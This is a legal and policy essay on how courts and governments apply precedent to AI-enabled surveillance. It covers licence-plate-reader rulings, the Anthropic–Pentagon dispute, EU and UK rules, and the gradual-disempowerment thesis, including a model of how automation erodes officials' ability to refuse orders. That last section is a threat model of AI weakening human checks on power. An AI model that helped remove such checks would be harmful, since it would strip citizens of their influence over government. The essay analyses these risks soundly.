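Trial judges have read the decision differently. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, wrote in Reason in September 2026 that there was good reason to expect it to prompt a rethinking of plate readers. But the first such ruling Kerr knew of, *United States v. Riley* in California, did not bear out that expectation. Detectives investigating two kidnappings had searched the databases of two cities and obtained four photographs of the defendant's car from each. The judge thought eight photographs were nothing like a complete record of someone's movements.

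On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Kyle*. A deputy sheriff, Freddie Alaniz, noticed Melisa Kyle's car mainly because it had a California plate, and looked it up in Flock's national database. The database showed more than 50 sightings of the car in several states over a month. Alaniz stopped Kyle, asked about her journeys, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. He had given "traffic violation" as one reason for the database search. Jacob Sullum wrote in Reason that Alaniz had not yet seen one, but *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he had seen the car change lanes without signalling.

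Hill excluded the drugs from evidence. Cars' visibility in public did not settle the matter, because people with phones are visible in public too. Hill accepted that the cameras reveal less than phones do, but found it unconstitutional for the police to catalogue everyone's whereabouts over a long period and consult the results whenever convenient. The deputy's weak reasons probably made the case easier, since he had no crime to investigate, whereas the California detectives were investigating two kidnappings.

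In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, called Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. According to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026), Lewis relied on the old rule about public roads and described a plate scan as a snapshot that a driver creates only by passing a camera. Hill had worried that plate readers might eventually become like a fleet of drones over a city, but Lewis answered that a court must rule on the facts as they are.

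The amounts of data in these cases do not explain the results:

| Case | Type of record | Amount | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone masts | About 101 points a day for 127 days | Yes |
| *Bowers* (2021) | Plate readers | 106 sightings in four and a half months | No |
| Norfolk (January 2026) | Plate readers, one city | 42 to 63 matches in 21 days | No |
| *Chatrie* (June 2026) | Google Location History | About 60 points in two hours | Yes |
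| *Riley* (September 2026) | Plate readers, two cities | Eight photographs | No |
| *Kyle* (October 2026) | Plate readers, national | More than 50 sightings in a month | Yes |

The Norfolk and *Chatrie* totals follow from the rates in the rulings, and the *Bowers* figures come from an Ohio judge's list of earlier cases in the blog post *N.D.Ohio*. The two hours in *Chatrie* contained about as many points as three weeks in Norfolk. Kyle's car appeared less than twice a day, less often than the Norfolk residents' cars. Judges who disagree about plate readers therefore differ on whether to compare them with security cameras or with phones, rather than on the number of points.

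Most courts still treat license plate readers like security cameras. Sullum describes challenges to the readers as almost uniformly unsuccessful, and a California judge dismissed another one, against San Jose, the day after Hill's ruling. Tokson, a law professor, thinks the recent federal and state cases favor the challengers. Neither Hill's ruling nor Lewis's binds other judges, so the appeals courts will have more influence.

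Several appeals courts have such cases before them. The Norfolk residents have appealed to the court that decided the Baltimore case, and Smalley reported on 7 October that their appeal was still pending. The appeals court that covers Alabama heard arguments in July over an earlier ruling by Lewis, and the State of Georgia (2026) and 15 other states support the government in that case. *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate* (Bilyk, 2026) describes a third appeal, over Illinois's cameras. The fourth comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, where the judge in *United States v. Sturdivant* called the question "close and difficult". *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026) reports that two civil liberties groups filed a brief in that appeal on 9 November.

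### The mosaic theory and its problems

The mosaic theory is the most direct claim that quantity can change the legal character of surveillance. Judges traditionally assess each police act separately and find no search unless one of those acts is itself a search. Under the mosaic theory, many acts can together be a search even if none is on its own. The example of the unlimited constables shows the theory's appeal, since each constable may lawfully watch a resident, but together they would leave the town with no privacy in public. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about compiled criminal records in *Reporters Committee*, though under a different law.

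Kerr set out the practical objections in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Applying the theory means deciding how long surveillance can last before it becomes a search, which kinds of surveillance count towards the total, and whether to add together the work of two police forces. If a tenth day of watching turns all ten days into a search, it is unclear whether the first nine were lawful when they happened. An officer cannot easily comply with a rule that depends on what colleagues do later. Kerr concluded that courts should reject the theory and keep judging each act separately.

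Kagan raised much the same difficulties in a footnote to *Chatrie*, but used them against the government. She asked whether police who could get six hours of location data without a warrant could ask for the morning and then, after half an hour's break, the afternoon, and whether state and federal investigators could have six hours each. The difficulty of drawing a line is therefore not an argument for either side, since a court can avoid drawing one by protecting all of the data or none of it. The court needs some other reason to choose between those options.

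The line-drawing objection is also weaker than it looks, since a legislature could set a limit of seven days. Judges are less free to pick a number because they are supposed to find their rules in the Constitution. This is a reason to prefer legislation to the mosaic theory, but it doesn't disprove the theory's claim about what a month of tracking reveals.

### Restoring the balance

In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), Kerr argued that judges respond to new technology by trying to preserve an older balance between the police and the people they investigate. In his account, judges tighten the rules on police when a tool gives the police new power and loosen them when a tool helps criminals. For example, the Supreme Court let the police search cars without a warrant in 1925, partly because a car can drive away while an officer looks for a judge. In 2001 it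 required a warrant for using a thermal camera that could detect heat from inside a house.

The theory explains *Carpenter* well, because Roberts compared phone records with what the police could do before the digital age. It also avoids a weakness in Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule, because under it judges compare each new tool with the original balance rather than with the previous tool.

The theory's main difficulty is deciding what the balance was. Plate readers give the police a record of movements that they never had before. But a police chief could say that the readers merely restore the balance, because cars had earlier given burglars a quick way out of town that they didn't have when the Fourth Amendment was written. Judges have no agreed way to measure either effect. They may also miss changes that weaken the police, such as encrypted messages, which take away evidence that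 detectives used to have. The theory works best for a large and one-sided change, such as being able to find out where a stranger was last month by typing a number, which nobody could do in 1791 or 1983.

### Is the analysis itself a search?

None of the leading cases concerns a town adding software to street cameras it already has, as in France. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, considers that situation in *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*. He argues that analysing a scene is a separate act from watching or recording it, and that the resulting data give the police the kind of power over everyone's movements that troubled the justices in *Carpenter*. If he is right on both points, the police conduct a search when they run the software, even if no officer ever types a query.

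Much of Ferguson's argument fits the facts, since the database exists whether or not anyone consults it. Kagan's principle that a search does not depend on what it finds also supports him. The most obvious objection, made in the Norfolk ruling, is that photographs nobody has looked at reveal nothing about anyone. The Supreme Court has also held that a trained dog's sniff for drugs is not a search, because it reveals only whether something illegal is present. A city could make the same argument for a program that examines everybody and reports only illegal weapons, but not for one that stores a description of every passer-by.

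Judges may worry more about the consequences of treating use of the software as a search than about the logic. A warrant has to name a particular place to search and rest on good grounds for suspicion, and no police force has good grounds to suspect everyone who crosses a square. If running the software is a search, no ordinary warrant could authorise it for a whole city, and officials would have to persuade a court that it was reasonable without one. Requiring a warrant for each query would be much less drastic, but it would leave the database in place, and people would have to trust officials not to search it without a warrant.

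### From the extract to the database

For phone locations held by companies, *Chatrie* replaces a test of amount with a test of the kind of record. As Alito bluntly but fairly summarizes it, the police now need a warrant for any such data, however brief the period and however innocuous the request, though the majority kept an exception for emergencies. Officers can follow this rule more easily than the old one because they can tell in advance what kind of record they are requesting.

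The size of the database still matters, though, although the amount the police take from it no longer does. Kagan's reason for protecting even two hours of data was that the police can draw it from a record of all of a person's movements. This makes little practical difference with phones, because nearly all such databases are vast. But plate readers range from a single camera at a car park to Flock's national network, so a judge has to decide whether a particular system holds enough data for the same reasoning to apply.

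This helps explain the rulings since June. The judge in *Riley* counted photographs, Hill stressed the long period, and Lewis thought that each camera collects only a small amount of information. None of them treated plate scans as protected simply because they record locations. That rule would be clear, but it seems it would also cover a shop's security tape, since the tape shows who was at the till at noon, and *Carpenter* did not call the use of security cameras into question.

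If courts judged the database instead of the extract, they would still have to decide how many cameras per mile are too many, and whether to count those in the next town. Davis looked at Norfolk's own network, while the deputy in Oklahoma searched a national one supplied by the same company. But a court would have to answer these questions only once for each system, not for every search, and a police department could find out whether its system was lawful before anyone used the cameras.

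Software on ordinary street cameras could fill many of the gaps that Norfolk's defence depended on. If a city ran video analytics on 5,000 cameras and could follow people from one to the next, its records would be much closer to Baltimore's aerial record than to those from 75 clusters of plate readers. Davis and Lewis both declined to rule on such a network before anyone builds one.

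## When precedent is a poor guide to AI policy

Judges reason from precedent whether they compare a license plate reader to a security camera or to a phone. Officials do the same when they treat a new program as a version of something they have already approved. This reasoning requires a past case, the reason it was decided as it was, and a claim that the new case is similar in the way that matters to that reason.

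In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Company* (1896), New York's highest court decided whether a steamboat company had to repay $160 stolen from a passenger's cabin. Under an old rule, an innkeeper had to repay guests for stolen money even if he had not been careless, but railways did not owe this to passengers in sleeping cars. The court ruled for the passenger because the reason for the innkeeper's duty also applied to the steamboat, even though a steamboat looks more like a train than an inn. Like guests in private rooms at an inn, passengers in cabins had to trust an owner whose staff could easily rob them.

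The judges would have reached the opposite result if they had relied on the outward likeness between a boat and a train. Likewise, a camera with software looks like a camera, but that does not show whether the reason for allowing cameras also applies to the software.

### Chains of small likenesses

Precedent becomes less reliable when people use each new case as the starting point for the next. Suppose the people who approved a camera system cared about ten of its features, such as how long it keeps recordings and who may see them, and its owner changes a different one each year. Each version shares nine of the ten features with the last, so every change seems well supported, but after ten years none of the original features is left.

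The reason can also change along the way. A town may start recording its streets to solve robberies, keep the recordings longer because it already has them, and then search them for reasons unrelated to robberies because it would be wasteful not to. Rizzo and Whitman note in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that actions in law and public policy usually require justification, so a slippery slope there involves a series of arguments as well as a series of actions.

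In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defined a slippery slope broadly, as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision you oppose. The first decision can do this simply by making the second cheaper, even if the second doesn't follow logically from it.

Volokh's example is a plan to put video cameras on street lamps. In an imaginary town, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent storage, and 60% want cameras with both. But 30% of each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much.

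| What voters want | Share of voters | Votes to buy cameras | Votes to add face recognition later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Cameras only | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Cameras with face recognition | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 56% | 60% |

If the town had proposed cameras and face recognition together at the start, only 42% would have voted for them. Once the cameras are up, the objection to their cost disappears and a majority votes for face recognition, so people who wanted only cameras helped bring about something they opposed.

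The example assumes that adding face recognition costs nothing extra. If a sixth or more of its supporters objected to the price, support would fall to 50% or less and the proposal would fail. Cost was a serious obstacle in 2003, but it is a smaller one now that analysing video is cheap. The example is also less alarming than it looks, because 60% of the voters wanted face recognition all along and only the price stopped them.

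The outcome is harder to defend if the town never holds the second vote. Suppose 20% want no cameras, 40% want only cameras, and 40% want face recognition as well. The cameras still win with 56%. Face recognition would lose its own vote 40% to 60%, but if officials treat the first approval as a precedent that covers new software, the town gets it despite the majority's opposition.

Lower costs are only one of Volokh's mechanisms. A successful trial may also persuade doubters that the government can manage something larger. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh explained that people may infer from a rule's existence that the reasons for it are probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. But Volokh did not treat the risk as grounds for refusing every first step. A police force could in theory lead to a police state,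 but countries accept that risk because they need police.

### Choices that an old rule never made

A single new technology can make an old rule unclear. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the law professor Lawrence Lessig imagined a computer worm that the government releases to find a stolen secret document. The worm copies itself between computers, searches every disk, and reports only those that contain the document. It doesn't slow down anyone's computer, and most people never know it was there.

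It is not clear whether the worm carries out the kind of search that the Fourth Amendment restricts. The framers might have objected to eighteenth-century searches because they disturbed innocent people, or because they let officials look through private papers without suspicion. They did not have to say which mattered more, because an officer who ransacked a house did both. The worm searches without suspicion but disturbs no one. Lessig called this a latent ambiguity that technology had exposed. Judges who say they are only applying the old rule are choosing between the two objections themselves.

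Courts may apply precedent badly to a new technology and take decades to correct the mistake. In 1928 the U.S. Supreme Court held that police had not conducted a search when they tapped telephone lines outside suspects' homes, because they had not entered the property. The court did not abandon that reasoning until 1967.

### What precedent is good for

Precedent keeps treatment equal and the law predictable, so a company can know before it builds a product whether a town may lawfully buy it. It also restrains people in a panic, since a minister who wants emergency powers after an attack has to explain why existing powers are not enough.

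Precedent also protects against bad rules for particular inventions. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made this argument in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). Many court cases concern people who sold horses or were kicked by them, but a course on "the law of the horse" would be a poor way to learn contract or injury law. Easterbrook thought lawyers should study the general rules and apply them to computers. He argued that lawyers' predictions about new technology were likely to be wrong, and that a special law based on them would probably be wrong too.

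Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 is an example of the danger of applying old rules to new technology. It required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle with a red flag, and limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Legislators were thinking of heavy steam engines, but much of the Act still applied to the light motor cars of the 1890s until Parliament relaxed the rules in 1896.

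Easterbrook's advice works well when the reason for the general rule covers the new case. Stealing money through a computer is still theft, because the victim loses the money either way. The advice is less helpful when the general law permits something only because nobody could do it when legislators wrote the law. In those cases, someone may need to write a better general rule.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

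A contract for "all lawful purposes" permits any use that falls into such a gap in the law. The US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic was largely about whether a supplier should accept that. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had previously accepted these limits and, while they were in place, given the company a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

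The department based its position on the widely accepted precedent that a company that sells equipment to the armed forces does not decide how they use it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers, who would never have a veto over it. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, commanders had reason to worry about relying on Claude in a crisis. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*.

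Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the precedent did not fit. He said publicly that the law "has not yet caught up", and he told the department that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also objected on technical grounds that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Parnell and Amodei could both be right, because they may have meant different things by surveillance. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which introduced a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that no federal statute forbids the purchases of personal data that Amodei described. If an agency used a model to combine such data into profiles, many Americans would call it mass surveillance, but the department might well count it as a lawful purpose.

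Even if nobody has approved such profiles, that is a weak reason to leave the decision to Anthropic, which could change its terms at any time. The restriction was also only a contractual promise. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. The supposed veto was therefore weaker than Hegseth suggested, and so was the protection it offered Americans.

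### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted lawful use as the general standard, with some safeguards that Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. At first the deal did not explicitly prevent the department from buying Americans' data in bulk, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*. Within days OpenAI announced additional wording that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased data.

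The word "intentional" leaves some room for argument, but the department seems to have accepted from OpenAI something close to what it had refused from Anthropic. This fits the view of Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who told Axios that the dispute was more about personalities and politics than policy. The department's acceptance also shows that a contract can rule out a lawful use without making a model worthless to the armed forces.

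### Who should decide

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that in a democracy, neither the Pentagon nor a company should write these rules. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control of its tools within the law, but said that the lack of clear, current rules breeds distrust. Horowitz did not see much of a gap, since the Pentagon already had policies on AI and autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, so they are a weaker safeguard than a statute.

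Huddleston (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, wants Congress to decide. *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* proposes limits on how agencies use the data they hold, an end to bulk purchases from data brokers, changes to foreign intelligence law, and approval procedures such as warrants. None of these rules would apply only to AI, so they would largely satisfy Easterbrook. In the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, a conservative commentator also wants Congress to re-examine the law, and thinks communities installing cameras should consider that AI could use them to track people.

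Congress is the best of these candidates because it can limit every agency and every supplier at once, and voters can remove its members. But it is often slow, and until it acts the dispute will keep coming up in contracts. A supplier may refuse to sell for a use it thinks wrong, and the department may buy from someone else. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose its supplier.

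### What the courts have decided

The department went well beyond choosing another supplier. Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two procurement laws and announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

On 27 August, Lin set aside the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and that nothing in the law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with the company.

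On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that a company's motive does not matter. Anthropic pointed out that it had no kill switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. They also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI.

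The two readings of the statutes are compatible, because the laws use different words, but the judges disagreed about why the government had acted. The 2018 law also raises the usual problem with precedent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had been concerned with subversive and deceptive acts, not with a contractor that openly enforces its terms. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects that a law against malicious foreign espionage has become a way to pressure suppliers. The majority can reply that judges should apply the words Congress chose, and that "maliciously" appears beside only one of the verbs on the law's list. That reply is reasonable, but this reading lets the government use the law in a situation that Congress probably never considered.

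Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. On that date, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Whatever the court decides, it is unlikely to determine which kinds of AI surveillance are lawful. Lin wrote in March that such questions were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation".

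### Europe's line

The European Union made a new rule for live facial recognition, although police already had street cameras and photographs of wanted people and could have claimed that comparing the two by computer was nothing new. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using AI to identify people in public places in real time by their faces or other biometric features, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once and request approval within 24 hours.

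The Act is less strict about recorded footage. Police may search it for a particular suspect if they request approval within 48 hours, and they do not need approval for a first attempt to identify someone from evidence of a crime. In May, the EU's legislators agreed to postpone these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, along with other rules for high-risk systems, but they left the ban on live identification in place.

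A clear line between live and recorded video is easy for police to follow, but it only loosely matches the dangers. Live identification lets officers stop someone on the spot. Searching recordings can reveal who attended a meeting last month, and this power to look into the past troubled American judges. The Act's ban also depends on biometric data, so it probably does not cover software that tracks a person by a red coat and a rucksack, a gap that would not have surprised Easterbrook. The Act does not apply to military or national security uses, so it would not have settled a dispute like Anthropic's.

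### A British court's line

British judges reached a narrower result using general law. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition to scan Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, near a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest the following March. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal did not accept that the rules for ordinary police photographs decided the case. The judges noted that the technology was new and automatic, processed sensitive data, and scanned large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police.

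In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition for three reasons. The force's policies left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to scan, its data protection assessment was inadequate, and it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court did not forbid the technology, and it agreed with the lower court that scanning Ed Bridges had been proportionate. A police force could therefore comply by correcting these failings.

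Unlike the AI Act, the principle in *Bridges* does not depend on a particular technique. Giving officers too much freedom to choose their targets is much the same problem whether the software recognises faces or coats. But a court can apply the principle only after somebody sues, and Bridges won more than two and a half years after the first scan. France avoids that delay by requiring a specific law beforehand.

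### False claims of novelty

People can exploit the claim that AI is new as easily as the claim that it resembles older technology. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When Moffatt asked for the money, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and made the airline pay. Customers need to be able to rely on what a company tells them, whether an employee or a program wrote it.

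Governments can use a technology's novelty to ask for more power or less scrutiny. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges at the hearing in Anthropic's case suggested that AI's unpredictability helped justify the department's decision. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability may be a reason for the armed forces to be careful with every AI model, but it is a poor reason to single out one supplier. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

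Suppliers also benefit from claims that AI is novel. When Anthropic tells the government that AI fundamentally changes what surveillance can do, it is both warning about its product and advertising it. The warning may still be true. Anyone who relies on a precedent should have to show that the reason for it still applies, and anyone who claims that AI makes a practice new should have to identify the reason that no longer does.

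### Checking a precedent before the next step

Before relying on precedent to approve an AI system, a council or legislature can write down why the original decision-makers allowed the practice, using records from the time, such as debates or public notices. If the records give no reason, the approval is weak support for anything beyond the original system. The council or legislature can then compare the proposed system with the original to see whether the reason still holds. If it goes ahead, it can set a point at which it must decide again before anyone extends the system.

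Government purchases of personal data show how this would work. Two plausible reasons for allowing them are that agencies should be able to buy what any company can buy, and that scattered commercial records reveal little about most people. The first reason still holds, but the second fails when a model can combine the records into a profile of anyone. Agencies could still rely on the old reasons to buy shipping records when investigating a foreign arms dealer. Searching Americans' movements in bulk would need a new decision. Congress might allow it for three years, only with a warrant, and require another vote before agencies link the data to another source.

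For the last stage, Volokh suggests that decision-makers ask what information, tools, experience and legal power a step would give the government, and which later steps each would make easier. They can also deliberately make a later step more expensive. A town that wants cameras without face recognition could buy ones that don't work with it, though this is harder now that software can analyse ordinary video.

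Reviews take time, so a council should save them for changes that might pass one of the four tests. It can require a review when, for example, a supplier adds a new function, someone connects the system to another database, or officials want to keep records for longer. The permission should also lapse if nobody renews it, because officials have little reason to reach a decision while the software keeps running. When the legal basis for France's camera trial lapsed in 2025, the government had to ask Parliament again.

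## What this means for gradual disempowerment

A permission that expires protects people only if someone can make officials stop using it. Parliaments, courts and voters have had that power partly because governments need people to carry out their orders. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that AI could end this need without anyone seizing power. People would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaced them in many small steps, each sensible enough by itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the idea.

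### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues first claim that large systems such as governments and economies broadly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees it. Their second claim is that people keep these systems serving them both explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. They consider the implicit influence easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

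Third, if AI does the work, people lose some of both kinds of influence. Fourth, where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. Fifth, the systems affect one another, so a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money lobbying for laws that let it replace more. The sixth claim is that if all this continues, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to secure food and shelter.

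None of these steps requires an AI that wants power or disobeys its owner. The first two are close to ordinary political science, while the sixth is far from anything observed so far. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is specific enough to check in the case of the state.

### Taxes, soldiers and law

Most governments depend on taxes on people's work and spending, so they have had a reason to educate people and keep them productive. If revenue from AI companies' profits replaced these taxes, that reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to its citizens.

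*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but adds that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and subsidies. They illustrate the worry better than poor countries would, because people there can live fairly comfortably without having much say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's source of income does not by itself determine whether its people have a say. One drawback of the paper's proposed remedy, a tax on AI use, is that it would make the government's income depend on AI. Payments to citizens from such a tax might relieve poverty, but they would also give the state leverage over citizens who had lost their own influence on it.

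Security forces restrain a government in two ways. If it treats them or their families too badly, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers may also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance weaken both restraints.

The law depends on people too, because they draft it, interpret it and decide how strictly to enforce it. If AI systems took over this work, the law could become too complicated for anyone to use without AI. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a related possibility, in which officials still sign decisions but can choose only among policies the machines make feasible.

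The argument about the state therefore rests mainly on lost refusal. That test strictly concerns staff who could object, but the point about taxes extends it to citizens, who can strike, emigrate or work less. The other tests matter less here because a government with new uses for its records and fewer practical limits would be more dangerous, but would still have to persuade many people to act on what it learned.

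### A model of refusal

Suppose an order can be carried out only if all n officials comply, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. The probability that they all comply is 0.99^n.

| Officials needed | Chance that all comply | Chance that someone refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 250 | 8% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 50 | 61% | 39% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% |

Replacing the first 250 officials hardly weakens the check, because at least one of the other 250 will probably still refuse. Most of the protection disappears later, as the number of remaining officials falls from about 250 to five.

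Suppose the government buys one program after another, and each removes the need for a tenth of the remaining officials. After 44 programs, about five officials are left. No single program lowers the chance of a refusal by more than about four percentage points, but together they reduce it from 99% to 5%. A reviewer who asked whether each program was accurate, lawful and good value could honestly approve all 44. As with other chains of small steps, the reviewer would have to compare the office with the original one to see how much the chance of a refusal had fallen.

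The result depends heavily on the assumption that officials decide independently. If they all thought alike, so that either everyone refused or nobody did, the chance of compliance would be 99% with five officials or with 500, and having more officials would add no protection.

Real refusals also depend on the order. Suppose nobody objects to 90% of orders, but the other 10% are outrageous enough that each official has a 10% chance of refusing. The average refusal rate is still 1%. Five hundred officials would all comply with 90% of orders, and five would all comply with 96%. The small overall difference hides a large one for outrageous orders, which have practically no chance of getting past 500 officials but a 59% chance of getting past five. An agency that measured only how often its staff obstructed orders, and not which orders they obstructed, would miss most of the safeguard it was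 losing.

The model's other weak assumption is that one refusal is enough to stop an order. A government can usually replace one person. If an order goes to 500 officials, it might fail only when more than 50 refuse. If each official independently has a 1% chance of refusing, only five will refuse on average, so the order will almost never fail unless some refusals lead other officials to refuse.

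It can do so quickly. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest voltage. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused first, only four of 40 went that far. Research on coups points the same way, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* concludes from it that visible signs of who is in control influence whether military units comply.

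Milgram also tried giving people a minor task while somebody else operated the switch, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. A program that divides a job into small pieces may therefore make each official less likely to refuse, as well as reducing their number. The Moscow police officer who receives only an alert about a wanted person is in much the same position as those 37.

### When people refused, and when they did not

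On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany against the communist government. Thousands of police, soldiers and militia members were ready to stop them, and hospitals had prepared for casualties, but the forces held back. Some of the militia had not turned out, local officials had no clear instruction from Berlin, and the crowd was far larger than anyone had planned for. In Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament during a coup by communist hardliners, and the coup collapsed within days.

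The result was different in Beijing, where General Xu Qinxian refused in May 1989 to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters. His superiors removed him and a court martial sent him to prison, but the army went in without him and took part in the killings of early June. Xu is an almost exact example of the single official whom a government can replace.

The historian Christopher Browning described a worse case in *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion of nearly 500 men told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów in Poland, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, an initial refusal rate of 2% or 3%, well above the model's 1%. Others dropped out during the day, but the rest still killed some 1,500 people.

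These cases suggest that refusal is an unreliable check that matters most in a crisis, when officials doubt that the government will last. They also give reasons to value what remains of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow human disobedience. An army that wanted to allow it would have to design its systems to do so and accept some loss of speed.

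Refusal can also do harm. Many sheriffs and school boards in the American South resisted court orders to end racial segregation, and a system that carried out those orders automatically would have admitted Black children to white schools sooner. Kulveit and colleagues need to claim only that a government which depends on many people cannot go too far against all of them, which does not require officials to be good.

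### The staff of a secret police

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, shows how many people close surveillance once needed. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and about 189,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million. That is one employee for every 180 people, or one for every 59 if informants are included.

In 2018, a city police department in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, nearly twice the population of East Germany. Recognising faces is a much narrower job than the Stasi's, since it doesn't reveal what people say in private. But language models can read private messages, and people now write down much that an informant would once have had to overhear.

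The Stasi is mixed evidence for the argument. Its staff could endanger it, as the intelligence officer Werner Stiller did when he fled to the West with secret files in 1979. But they also spied on their neighbours for nearly 40 years, and few openly refused. Needing 280,000 helpers made the government expensive to run and, when the helpers lost confidence in 1989, easy to bring down, but it did not make the government kind.

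Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that modern dictatorships seldom copy the Stasi partly because a large bureaucracy of human agents costs a lot and may threaten the dictator, and because informers damage trust and economic growth. Digital surveillance needs fewer agents and is easier to disguise.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether AI helps a government control its citizens. It matches 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with government contracts in the same places, including 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial recognition software.

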